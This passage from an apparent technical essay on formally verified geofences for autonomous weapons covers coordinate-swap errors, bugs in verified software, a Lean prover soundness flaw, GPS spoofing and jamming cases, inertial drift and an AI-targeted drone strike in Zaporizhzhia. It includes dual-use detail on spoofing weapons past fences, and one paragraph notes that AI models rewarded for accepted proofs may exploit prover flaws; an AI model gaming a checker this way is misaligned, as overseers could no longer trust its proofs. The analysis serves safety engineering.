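Checking the fence's area, edge lengths or distance from the launch point would also miss the error, because the swap mirrors the map across a diagonal line through the launch point and leaves all three unchanged. The swap does reverse the order of the corners, from counterclockwise in the original fence, (8, 3), (12, 3), (12, 5) and (8, 5), to clockwise in the swapped one, (3, 8), (3, 12), (5, 12) and (5, 8). NASA's PolyCARP accepts only counterclockwise polygons, so it would reject the swapped fence. But if the loading program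 automatically put the corners into counterclockwise order, this check would miss the error too.

Swapping latitude and longitude usually moves the fence much farther. A fence around Berlin would end up in the sea near the island of Socotra, about 5,500 kilometres away. The table compares checks for both cases.

| Check before launch | Swap in a local grid | Swap of latitude and longitude near Berlin |
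|---|---|---|
| All values are possible | Misses it | Misses it, but would catch it in Korea, where the swapped latitude would be about 127 degrees |
| The fence is within the weapon's range | Misses it | Catches it |
| The area matches the plan | Misses it | Catches it, because the area grows by about 60 per cent |
| The corners run counterclockwise | Catches it | Catches it |
| A known landmark is inside the fence | Catches it | Catches it |
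| A second person looks at the stored fence on a map | Catches it | Catches it |

The landmark check works only if the landmark's coordinates bypass the faulty loading program, which would otherwise swap them too. The map can also hide the error. If the display software swaps north and east when it reads the weapon's memory, it reverses the first swap, and the fence appears on the screen where the user drew it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a related problem, in which reviewers found a false proof that had been accepted because two trusted programs read the same text differently. It recommends testing such programs against each other.

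Swaps of this kind are also easy to prevent. A file format can label every number as east or north, and a programmer can give the two quantities different types so that the compiler rejects any code that uses one in place of the other. Neither measure stops a user from entering the coordinates of the wrong village.

If the east and north coordinates are swapped in the position reading but not in the fence, the fence's corners stay in the right order and all the checks on the stored fence pass. Someone at the launch site can catch this error by carrying the weapon 100 metres east and checking that the east coordinate is the one that changes.

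### Vehicles that differ from their model

The first Starship broke up later than its engineers had expected. A smaller mismatch between a vehicle's expected and actual behaviour could let a drone cross a geofence. If the model assumes that a multicopter brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the monitor allows it 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s. With a heavier munition on board, it might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 112.5 metres. Unless the margin contains some other allowance, the drone would then cross the boundary by more than 20 metres, even though the monitor gave the order exactly when the theorem requires.

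The model of a program's surroundings can also be wrong. The algorithms in Chapar, another system that Fonseca and colleagues examined, assume that the network never loses or repeats a message, but Chapar's servers communicated over a protocol that can do both. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with old. A fence program similarly depends on its position driver. If the driver delivers a one-second-old position as though it were new, a vehicle moving at 40 m/s is 40 metres from where the program places it. A time stamp on each reading lets the program reject old ones.

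Some mismatches between the model and the real drone can be measured. A drone can make a short braking test after take-off, with its actual load, and enlarge the margin if it stops more slowly than the model predicts, but it cannot test in advance how it will brake with a damaged rotor.

### Faulty tools and unproved code

The best evidence on where bugs occur in verified software comes from Fonseca and colleagues, who spent more than eight months looking for them in IronFleet, Chapar and a third system, Verdi. They read the code, tested the programs with disordered network traffic and disk errors, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

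| Place | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the verified program to the network and disk, including its libraries and run-time environment | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive but should be interpreted with care. The researchers also counted a year's bug reports for four unverified systems. Of the 58 reports about parts that the verified systems also have, 12 concerned the protocol. At that rate, a sample of 11 bugs would include no protocol bugs about 8 per cent of the time by chance. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the raw counts, because the verified systems were small research prototypes. Still, they give a persuasive explanation for the absence of protocol bugs, which is that a verified part can fail only if the programmer makes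 a mistake and the specification or the tools have a gap that hides that same mistake.

One of the tool bugs let IronFleet's build tool report that verification had succeeded when the prover had crashed, even for a program that asserted something false. A geofence developer can guard against this by regularly submitting a program with a known error and stopping work if the tools accept it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern with a different method in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, treating any result that differed from the rest as probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced faulty code without a warning.

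Tests using programs generated by Csmith found six bugs in the front end of CompCert, the verified compiler. The front end had no proof at the time. About six years of processor time revealed no bugs in the proved part that optimises programs. The tests did not cover floating-point code, which fence programs use heavily, because Csmith did not generate it. CompCert's floating-point support therefore rests on its proof and on other tests. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews later bugs and again finds none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage of the compiler, which expands and prints the machine instructions.

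The same pattern appeared in lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in April 2026 in which another AI agent ran the program almost 106 million times with damaged and hostile files. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory error in the run-time code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The program that reads a weapon's boundary file is in the same position as that archive reader.

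In all these cases, the core of the prover, the part that checks each step, still works correctly. In July 2026, someone published a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and a flaw in Lean's core caused it to accept the proof. A separately written checker accepted it too. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, shows that the same flaw allowed a proof that 0 = 1. Once a prover accepts a false statement, it can be used to prove anything, including that a fence never permits release outside its area.

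A user identified the flaw three days after the false proof appeared, and a corrected test version of Lean followed a day later. The proof was a deliberate forgery, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* is probably right that people rarely stumble into such a flaw. But an AI model that developers reward for every accepted proof may find the flaw without anyone intending it to. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". A weapon developer who uses AI-written proofs should therefore keep them and check them again after each correction to the prover. A second check in a prover of a different design, such as PVS, would be better still, but it requires translating the whole proof.

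### Hardware that departs from its model

A proof about machine code relies on a description of the processor, and the description can be wrong. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on numbers inside certain instructions, and Yang and colleagues found two bugs that made CompCert produce larger numbers. The next tool in the chain rejected them, so no faulty program resulted. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* recommends checking the model of the instructions against the actual processor as the most useful way to increase trust in the compiler.

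Processors of the same family can also differ. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a verified library from the company Cryspen that calculates SHA-3 digests, a kind of digital fingerprint. On processors that lack a special instruction for this, the library used substitute code that passed the wrong values and produced wrong digests without any error message. The bug was in the software but appeared only on those processors. Symbolic Software is a harsh critic of Cryspen, but Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* also acknowledges several bugs in nine years of use of an older verified library. Weapon makers often change chips during a production run, and they need to repeat the tests on each new chip.

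Hardware can also fail. Radiation or an ageing chip can flip a single binary digit in memory, which could change the one-dimensional fence's upper limit from 12,000 metres to 28,384. The program would then permit release more than 16 kilometres beyond the boundary, and the proof would still hold for the limit now in memory. Designers can have the program store the limit in two places and block release if the copies differ, or they can use memory that corrects such errors. Both measures protect against one flipped digit far better than against a failing power supply that corrupts everything at once.

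### Can a proof guarantee anything about the physical world?

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to their effects on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that this could make even very powerful AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general scheme that needs a world model, which describes how the system and its surroundings behave, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not be complete. Where feasible, it should allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

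Critics reply that nobody can make the models good enough. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a prover to use, and even if they did, the prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demands of one proposal to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

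A fence avoids most of these difficulties. Its world model contains only upper limits on wind speed, position error and reaction time (half a second), and no biology. The designer can assume the worst wind instead of predicting it. In the earlier example, a fixed-wing aircraft needed a margin of about 175 metres in a wind of 10 m/s. The same formula gives about 244 metres for 20 m/s, so allowing for twice the wind speed takes up about 70 metres more of the usable space along each edge.

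This caution has a limit. The aircraft flies at 30 m/s, and a stronger wind than that would carry it out of the area in any direction it turned, whatever the margin. The theorem has to assume that such winds do not occur, and only weather records can support that. The critics are right about this part, but the damage is easy to calculate. If the proof is sound, a breach requires at least one false assumption:

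```
P(breach)  ≤  P(assumption 1 is false)
              + P(assumption 2 is false) + ...
```

If the proof uses five assumptions and each is false on one flight in 10,000, a breach happens on at most one flight in 2,000. This bound adds the failure rates, so it holds even if the failures are not independent, whereas multiplying the failure rates of an autopilot and its monitor requires independence. The proof lets engineers measure wind, braking and position error separately, often from existing records, instead of testing every combination in flight. The guarantee is still statistical, and it applies only in conditions similar to those measured.

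In 2025, supporters of the programme answered their critics by predicting that AI would make theorem proving and verified hardware cheap and widely available. That would narrow the gaps in tools, surrounding code and chip design, but it would not fix a wind record that is too short or a boundary in the wrong place.

Another answer is to learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research vision, with some early results, and argues for learned models that a verifier can analyse and whose error researchers can measure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, cautions that accurate predictions alone do not make a model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. For a geofence, the largest error matters more than the average. If a learned model predicts a drone's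 stopping distance to within a metre on 999 flights and underestimates it by 40 metres on an icy one, the drone can cross the boundary even though the model's average error is small.

The geofence software can also check some of the proof's assumptions during flight. If the measured wind exceeds the assumed limit, the software can withdraw permission to release and send the weapon home while it still has room to turn. Any violated assumption can trigger the fail-safe this way, provided the weapon can measure the relevant condition independently and in time.

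Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software tools but denies that they can replace work on AI safety. A verified geofence is such a tool, so he and his opponents could both support one. They would disagree about a specification such as "never strike a civilian vehicle", because no short list of limits describes how such a vehicle appears in camera images.

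## False positions, jamming and captured weapons

An enemy has good reason to make a weapon miscalculate its own position, because the movement limit, the release limit and much of the fail-safe depend on that calculation.

### The theorem and its condition

Let p be the vehicle's true position, x the position that its navigation system reports, and E the position error that the margin allows for. If the assumptions about wind, braking and hardware hold, the theorem for a movement limit is:

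```
IF    the distance between x and p is at most E at every moment
THEN  p is inside the fence at every moment
```

The theorem doesn't cover flights on which the first line is false. Suppose a multicopter hovers in the middle of a fence 800 metres wide, and a spoofer shifts its reported position west by 2 metres every second. The autopilot flies east at 2 m/s to compensate, so the reported position hardly changes. An autopilot that holds its position more precisely follows the false signal more closely. After 200 seconds the multicopter crosses the eastern boundary. At every check, the containment test correctly finds that x is inside, and the monitor correctly doesn't intervene.

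A spoofer can also make a vehicle inside the fence appear to be outside it. In the earlier fail-safe example, a fence breach is the most urgent trigger and cuts the motors, so an armed drone given a false position outside the fence would fall on whatever was below it.

The time limit is also vulnerable to spoofing, because receivers take the time from satellite signals. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) points out that spoofing can falsify both time and location. A weapon that relied on satellite time might keep searching after its limit had expired, so its mission clock should run independently of satellite signals from the moment of launch.

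### A hijacked drone in New Mexico and a lost one in Iran

In June 2012, a University of Texas team deceived the navigation system of a hovering drone from about 620 metres away at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as an unaltered Hornet Mini, a small helicopter similar to those that police forces use. The navigation system wrongly calculated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that a safety pilot took control when the drone was about 10 feet above the ground.

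The drone carried an altimeter that could have revealed the deception, and it measured its height only with the altimeter, not the satellite receiver. But it used the receiver's vertical speed to predict its height between altimeter readings, and this was enough for the false signals to bring it down. The receiver also had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the rest, but the check found nothing because the false signals were all consistent with each other.

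The team claims only short-term control of a drone that was hovering nearby. Shepard and colleagues write that crashing a drone this way is easy but steering it precisely is hard, because the attacker has to know the drone's true position throughout. An attacker doesn't need precise steering to push a drone out of its geofence.

The most famous military case is much less certain. In December 2011, a US RQ-170 surveillance drone came down in Iran with little damage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators and then spoofed its position, so that it landed in Iran as if it were near its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts have suggested that it switched to civilian signals when jamming blocked the military ones, but this remains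 conjecture.

Whatever happened to the RQ-170, the designer of a fence could make the mistake these experts describe. If the fence accepts civilian signals whenever the encrypted military ones disappear, an enemy can jam the military signals and then spoof the civilian ones, so the encryption adds little protection.

### Weapons sent off course in the Ukraine war

In May 2026, Lithuania accused Russia of using spoofing to send Ukrainian strike drones into NATO countries, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026). One drone had exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and on 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down another over Estonia. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. Ukraine apologised for the stray drones and blamed Russian interference, while Russia denied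 steering them.

Lithuania and Ukraine have reasons to blame Russia, which has its own reasons to deny responsibility. Outside researchers traced interference in the Baltic to two sites in Kaliningrad, both next to known Russian electronic-warfare units. This evidence supports the claim that Russia interferes with the signals, but it doesn't settle whether Russia steered the drones or only made them lose their way. The difference matters for a geofence because its program can detect lost signals and trigger the fail-safe, but a convincing false position wouldn't trigger it.

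Ukraine diverts Russian weapons too. Magyar Nemzet's *Ukrajna visszafordítja az orosz drónokat* (2024), citing Le Monde, reports that Ukraine diverted 95 drones in late November 2024. Several flew into Belarus, where fighters took off to find them. The maker of Lima, a Ukrainian spoofing system, says that Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones and over 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. The New York Times could not confirm this, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru*. Ukraine won't disclose how often interference, rather than a malfunction, brings a weapon down, and Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* notes that the two can be hard to tell apart. The totals are uncertain, but both sides keep paying for defences against interference, which suggests that it often works.

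Mint reports that interference can unintentionally divert a weapon into a civilian area. A Ukrainian commander said that one missile hit garages instead of its military target.

Civil aviation keeps continuous records of interference because airliners fly past these wars without being targets. BB.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026) gives official Latvian counts. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) compares reports from 2025 and 2023. Press Trust of India's *Rising GPS interference incidents raise safety concerns for pilots* (2025) gives IATA's rate of lost signals.

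| Source | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB.lv | Cases of GPS interference over Latvia | 26 in 2022 | 1,276 in 2025; 848 from January to October 2026 |
| Press Trust of India | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 31 in 2022 | About 59 in 2025 |
| IATA | Reported jamming | 2023 level | 67% higher in 2025 |
| IATA | Reported spoofing | 2023 level | 193% higher in 2025 |

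The Latvian figure for 2026 is 27.7 per cent lower than the figure for the same months of 2025, so interference doesn't rise everywhere every year. The loss rate for 2022 comes from relatively few flights, and some of the increase in reports may be due to better reporting.

False positions also cause false alarms. Hunt (2026) reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that interference affects about 900 flights a day and has set off "pull up" warnings in aircraft at safe heights. Some pilots silence these warnings, and the president of an international pilots' federation fears that pilots will stop trusting their safety systems. Soldiers might likewise disable a geofence or stop trusting it if false signals kept triggering it.

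### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Suppose a geofence fails on one flight in 100,000 when its position data are good, and on every flight when an enemy spoofs it convincingly. If spoofing happens on one trial flight in 100,000, testers will measure a failure rate of about two in 100,000. If an enemy then spoofs half the flights in a war, the same weapon's failure rate will rise to about one in two.

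A measured failure rate is an average over the conditions in the trials, weighted by how often each occurred. In a war, the enemy can change how often each condition occurs, which undermines both the measured rate and the earlier bound for an autopilot and its monitor.

A transmitter can also deceive many weapons at once, whereas random faults tend to affect one at a time. The enemy can wait to use it until the weapons are close to a town or to their own side's troops. Defense One adds that testers can harden a system only against known risks, and that an enemy will try to create unexpected ones.

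It is therefore more useful to describe what an enemy would have to do to defeat the fence, such as forge an encrypted signal or deceive two different kinds of sensor at once. Defences against spoofing and jamming make this harder, but none makes it impossible.

### Authenticated signals and better antennas

Civilian GPS signals have a public format and traditionally no protection against forgery. Cryptography can protect either the data in the signal or the code that the receiver uses to measure its distance from the satellite. Galileo, the European satellite system, protects the data with a service called OSNMA, which has been operational since July 2025. It works in three steps:

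1. The satellite sends data about its orbit and clock, with a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key.
2. About half a minute later, the satellite publishes the key.
3. The receiver recalculates the tag and checks that the key belongs to a chain of keys it already trusts.

To forge a tag, an attacker would need the key before the satellite publishes it. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock, or it might accept a tag made with a key that is already public.

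OSNMA doesn't authenticate a signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. A genuine message that arrives a microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 metres farther away, so an enemy who relays genuine signals can still produce a false position. The receiver also can't authenticate a message until the key arrives half a minute later, and in that time a weapon moving at 40 m/s travels 1,200 metres.

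Encrypted military signals also protect the code used to measure distance, which makes them much harder to forge. But every receiver has to hold a secret key, and an enemy can still jam the signals.

Some antennas can reject signals from the direction of a transmitter on the ground. Defense News reports that newer Ukrainian long-range drones carry such antennas, with cameras and inertial navigation as backups. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa* quotes Ramsey Faragher, head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation. He expects smart antennas to make Russian jammers useless eventually, but says the antennas are still expensive.

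### Cross-checks and terrain matching

Comparing a satellite receiver's position with another sensor's can expose a false position if the two sensors are independent. Different satellite systems are not very independent of each other. VietNamNet's *‘Lá chắn vô hình’ Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's Bukovel-AD can jam or falsify signals from the American, Russian, Chinese and European systems.

Inertial sensors are a better check because they need no outside signal. If the receiver reports an acceleration that the sensors don't detect, one of them must be wrong. Humphreys estimated in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives that a small drone's sensors might miss a false acceleration of up to 0.5 metres per second squared, while the better sensors in a larger aircraft might miss only up to 0.1 metres per second squared. At these accelerations, the position error would reach 50 metres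 after 14 seconds for the small drone and 32 seconds for the larger aircraft.

The check is even weaker against an error that builds up gradually. Many navigation systems use satellite positions to correct drift in their inertial sensors, so a false position can corrupt the measurements that should expose it.

In terrain matching, the weapon compares camera images or height measurements with a stored map. Mediafax describes drones that use cameras and terrain recognition to attack targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators. Terrain matching works poorly over water, snow or uniform fields, and cloud can block a camera. The method can also match the wrong place if two places look alike.

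Terrain matching is also vulnerable to interference. Ukrainian systems disrupt the radio altimeters and optical navigation of Russian cruise missiles, according to РБК-Украина's *Подмена координат и подавление Mesh-сетей*, which gives no figures. Many image matchers are neural networks, which are hard to verify. The fence program should therefore treat a terrain match as one measurement among several.

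### How long inertial navigation lasts

A weapon that loses its satellite signals can continue with inertial navigation, but small sensor errors accumulate. If an accelerometer's readings are off by a constant amount b, called its bias, the error in speed after t seconds is bt and the error in position is ½bt². The table uses a bias of one thousandth of g, or about 0.0098 metres per second squared, and assumes that the weapon knew its exact position and speed when it lost the signals.

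| Time without satellite signals | Position error | Distance flown at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 metres | 2.4 kilometres |
| 2 minutes | 71 metres | 4.8 kilometres |
| 200 seconds | 196 metres | 8 kilometres |
| 5 minutes | 441 metres | 12 kilometres |
| 10 minutes | 1,766 metres | 24 kilometres |

If the margin allows 200 metres for position error, the error exceeds that allowance after about 200 seconds. The error grows with the square of time, so an accelerometer with a hundredth of the bias makes the allowance last only ten times as long, or about 34 minutes.

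Gyroscope errors also matter over such periods. If the weapon's estimate of which way is down is off by 0.06 degrees, part of gravity looks like a sideways acceleration of one thousandth of g. A gyroscope that drifts by one degree an hour steadily increases this tilt error, which alone produces a position error of about 214 metres after five minutes.

VietNamNet reports, without naming a source, that Russian weapons that have lost their satellite signals drift by about 2 kilometres per 100 kilometres. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 2,000 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. A bias of one thousandth of g would put it almost 20 kilometres off course in that time, so the published figure implies an effective bias about ten times smaller. Even with the smaller bias, the error would exceed a 200-metre allowance after about 32 kilometres if it grows with the square of time.

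The fence program can enlarge its margin as the error grows, but the margins eventually cover the whole area inside the fence. For a fence 2 kilometres wide with a starting margin of 175 metres on each side, this happens after about 410 seconds. The weapon has to reach its safe state before then.

### The dilemma of the trigger

If a weapon disarms when jammed, an enemy can disarm it by jamming. But if it keeps operating, its position estimate eventually becomes too inaccurate to keep it inside the geofence. A designer can compromise by letting the weapon continue on inertial navigation only until its estimated position error exceeds a set limit.

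| Response to jamming | What the enemy gains | Main risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm at once | Protects every target it can cover with a jammer | Troops don't get a strike they need |
| Self-destruct at once | Destroys the weapon and influences where it comes down | Blast and fragments hit people below |
| Carry on without a limit | May make the weapon miss | The weapon strikes outside its area |
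| Carry on for 200 seconds, then disarm | Protects targets deep inside a large jammed area | The weapon strikes outside its area if its sensors are worse than assumed |

The compromise works well against small jammers. The Insider's *Russian forces hide fuel in milk tankers and jam Starlink*, citing Reuters, describes a Russian system that disrupts satellite internet links to Ukrainian drones over about 20 square kilometres. If a navigation jammer covered a circle of that area, about 5 kilometres across, a weapon flying at 40 m/s would cross it in just over two minutes, within the 200-second allowance. The allowance is of little use against transmitters that reach 450 kilometres.

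The same Russian system also shows a weakness in the earlier rule for a lost link. The drone in that example loiters for five minutes before it returns, so it might spend the whole wait inside the jammed area when it could have restored its link by flying on.

The choice also depends on how common jamming is. One Ukrainian officer told Mint that electronic warfare suppresses 70 to 95 per cent of the radio-controlled drones detected in his sector. Those drones depend on a radio link, which an autonomous weapon doesn't need. But if satellite jamming disarmed autonomous weapons at a similar rate, an army would have a strong reason to make the fail-safe harder to trigger. Better inertial sensors and terrain matching weaken that reason, because they let the weapon stay inside its geofence for longer without satellite signals.

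### What a captured weapon gives away

An enemy may capture a weapon that disarms and lands. Iran reportedly built drones based on the RQ-170 it captured. An enemy could also learn a captured geofenced weapon's stored boundary, any secret keys, and the margins and time limits that determine when its fail-safe acts.

The designer should assume that the enemy will learn everything except the keys. A proof remains valid under that assumption, but a fail-safe that works only while its timing is secret can't be relied on.

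Headquarters can digitally sign boundaries and orders with a private key that never leaves its custody. The weapon needs only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so capturing one weapon doesn't let the enemy send false boundaries to others. Military satellite codes are harder to protect because the receiver has to hold a secret key. That key should be valid only for a short time and stay inside a protected chip.

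Anti-tamper measures make it harder to extract such secrets or change the program. If sensors in the casing detect an attempt to open it, the weapon can erase its keys. Keys stored in memory that needs continuous power also disappear when the battery runs out. At start-up, the processor can refuse to run any program that lacks a valid signature. These measures can cause false alarms too. For example, a hard landing might erase the keys of a weapon that its own side has recovered.

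Anti-tamper measures mainly protect secrets and other weapons of the same type. An enemy with a well-equipped workshop can replace a captured weapon's entire computer, which also removes the geofence. The weapon's owner could do the same more easily.

Capture also gives the enemy time to look for flaws shared by every weapon of the same type. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard warns that a long deployment gives an enemy more time to find and exploit such flaws undetected. She cites a 2014 review that found significant vulnerabilities in nearly all the US weapon systems tested.

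Vignard asks whether operators could repair, recall or at least shut down such a weapon from a distance. Remote repair needs a channel that can change the software in flight, and an enemy might use it too. A channel that can only disarm the weapon is safer for people outside the fence, since a forged command would stop a strike but could not move the boundary.

### What can still be proved

Some properties of the fence program hold whatever signals the enemy sends. A prover can show that the program never grants permission to release while its spoofing alarm is active. If each check has a proved time limit, the prover can also show that the program withdraws permission within a tenth of a second of the alarm. These theorems concern only the program's behaviour, so they don't depend on the weapon's true position.

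A theorem about the true position has to limit what the enemy can do. Suppose the enemy can make the satellite position say anything but can't affect the inertial sensors. The program raises an alarm if the satellite and inertial positions differ by more than 50 metres. If t is the time since the last trustworthy fix of position and speed, and accelerometer bias is the only source of inertial error, then as long as there is no alarm:

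```
error of satellite position
    ≤  difference between the two positions
       + error of inertial position
    ≤  50 metres + ½bt²
```

With a bias of one thousandth of g, the undetected error is at most 68 metres after one minute and 121 metres after two. It stays within 200 metres for about 175 seconds. Against jamming alone, the same 200-metre allowance lasted about 200 seconds, so protecting against spoofing shortens the time by about 25 seconds. The weapon then needs a new fix from a source that the enemy can't falsify, such as a reliable terrain match. Otherwise it has to treat its position as lost, even if no alarm has sounded.

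The program can also guarantee detection within a stated time. Suppose the false position moves away from the true one at 5 m/s. If it starts moving straight after the trustworthy fix, the two estimates differ by more than 50 metres after at most 10.1 seconds. If it starts later, the inertial error may already be almost 50 metres in the same direction without having set off the alarm, and the difference can then take almost 26 seconds to exceed 50 metres. A program that runs ten checks a second therefore raises the alarm within 26 seconds, whenever the spoofing starts. If the false position moves away at less than about 1 m/s, growing inertial error could keep the difference below 50 metres until the 175-second limit, and only that limit would then protect the fence.

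The proof requires the inertial estimate to be independent of the satellite receiver after the last trusted fix. It would have failed for the Hornet Mini, because satellite data influenced the height estimate that the altimeter was supposed to keep correct. An isolating kernel can enforce the separation, but the designer then can't use satellite data to correct the inertial sensors between trusted fixes.

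With three independent position sources, the program can take the middle of the three east coordinates and the middle of the three north coordinates. If two sources are within 50 metres of the true position in both coordinates, the middle values are too, whatever the third source reports. This is easy to prove, but it assumes that the enemy can spoof only one source at a time.

Evidence for such limits can go out of date quickly. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russian ballistic missiles*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukraine found Chinese interference-rejecting antennas in Russian weapons in late 2024. Ukraine responded with a new version of Lima, and Russia added more antennas to some of its systems. If a proof had assumed the jammers of 2024, its theorem would still be true, but that assumption might no longer hold for the weapon.

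## What a geofence leaves open: the choice of target inside it

When no enemy interferes, the position is exact and every part of the fence works as proved, the weapon uses force only inside the permitted area. It can still strike the wrong object or person there. The three-line fence takes only the position as input, so inside that area it permits force whether the target is a school bus or a tank. In July 2026, a strike in Ukraine killed three civilians after a drone's software had apparently chosen the target.

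### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July, about six Molniyas, cheap Russian attack drones that resemble model aeroplanes, flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, and the drones had no radio link back, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

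The main source is a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular station, and that its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone navigated by terrain matching.

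In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), the Ukrainian specialist Beskrestnov describes drones that an operator can send in a certain direction and tell to look for the first warehouse. In the older and much more common arrangement, a pilot selects the target and the software only keeps the drone locked on to it for the last few seconds.

### What is established and what is inferred

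The attack is well documented, although accounts differ on the details. Glavcom's *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, a Ukrainian report from the same day, quotes the regional governor as saying that two people were killed and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. He said the drone hit the grounds of the station, but according to later accounts it hit the building nearby.

The hardware is also fairly certain. Kramer's newspaper photographed computer modules inside two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* names a different computer,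 the FlyCore FC-202, in another Molniya without antennas. Different drones may carry different computers, or some may carry both.

The claim that the software chose the target is an inference. The missing antennas do not prove it, because a drone without a radio could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The unencrypted code on the module is better evidence. Ukrainian officials say it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Reuters could not verify the reports independently, according to Irtafax's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*, and Outlook India (2026) mentions no public Russian confirmation. This drone's intended target is even less certain, because the drone hit a wall before reaching it.

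The Ukrainian account comes from one side in the war, but it is plausible because the hardware suits the task and several drones carried it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Other weapons of this kind may have killed people earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

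### Which fence would have prevented it

A release limit could have made the fuze arm only inside the station's grounds. If the drone hit the building next door, the limit would probably have kept it from exploding. If it hit the grounds, as the governor first said, the limit would have made no difference.

The fence also needs a margin for fragments and position error. Suppose the station is 60 metres across, fragments reach 50 metres and the position error is 10 metres. The weapon must be at least 60 metres inside the boundary, but no point in the station is more than about 30 metres from an edge, so the fence would block every release.

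| Limit | If the drone hit the building | If it hit the station's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze arms only inside the grounds | Probably no explosion | No effect |
| The same limit with a 60-metre margin | Probably no explosion | Probably no explosion |
| Keep-out zone over the whole city | The drone never arrives | The drone never arrives |

All three limits work only if operators choose to apply them. A geofence can protect civilians from a weapon that strays, but not from a user who chooses to attack them. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, the operators would have drawn the fence around the petrol station, and a perfect fence would have helped the drone explode there instead of at the apartment building.

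### Why "military objective" is not a property of an image

Proving that the weapon attacks only lawful targets would be better, but nobody can specify a lawful target in terms of what a camera records. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

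A petrol station might serve only commuters in the morning and fuel an armoured column in the afternoon. The propane tank beside it looks the same at both times. A program that receives only the image must give identical images the same answer, so if the tank's status has changed, the program is wrong at one of those times. More training images cannot correct this, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart. Longer observation can help establish an object's present use but not its purpose, which includes the enemy's intended use of it.

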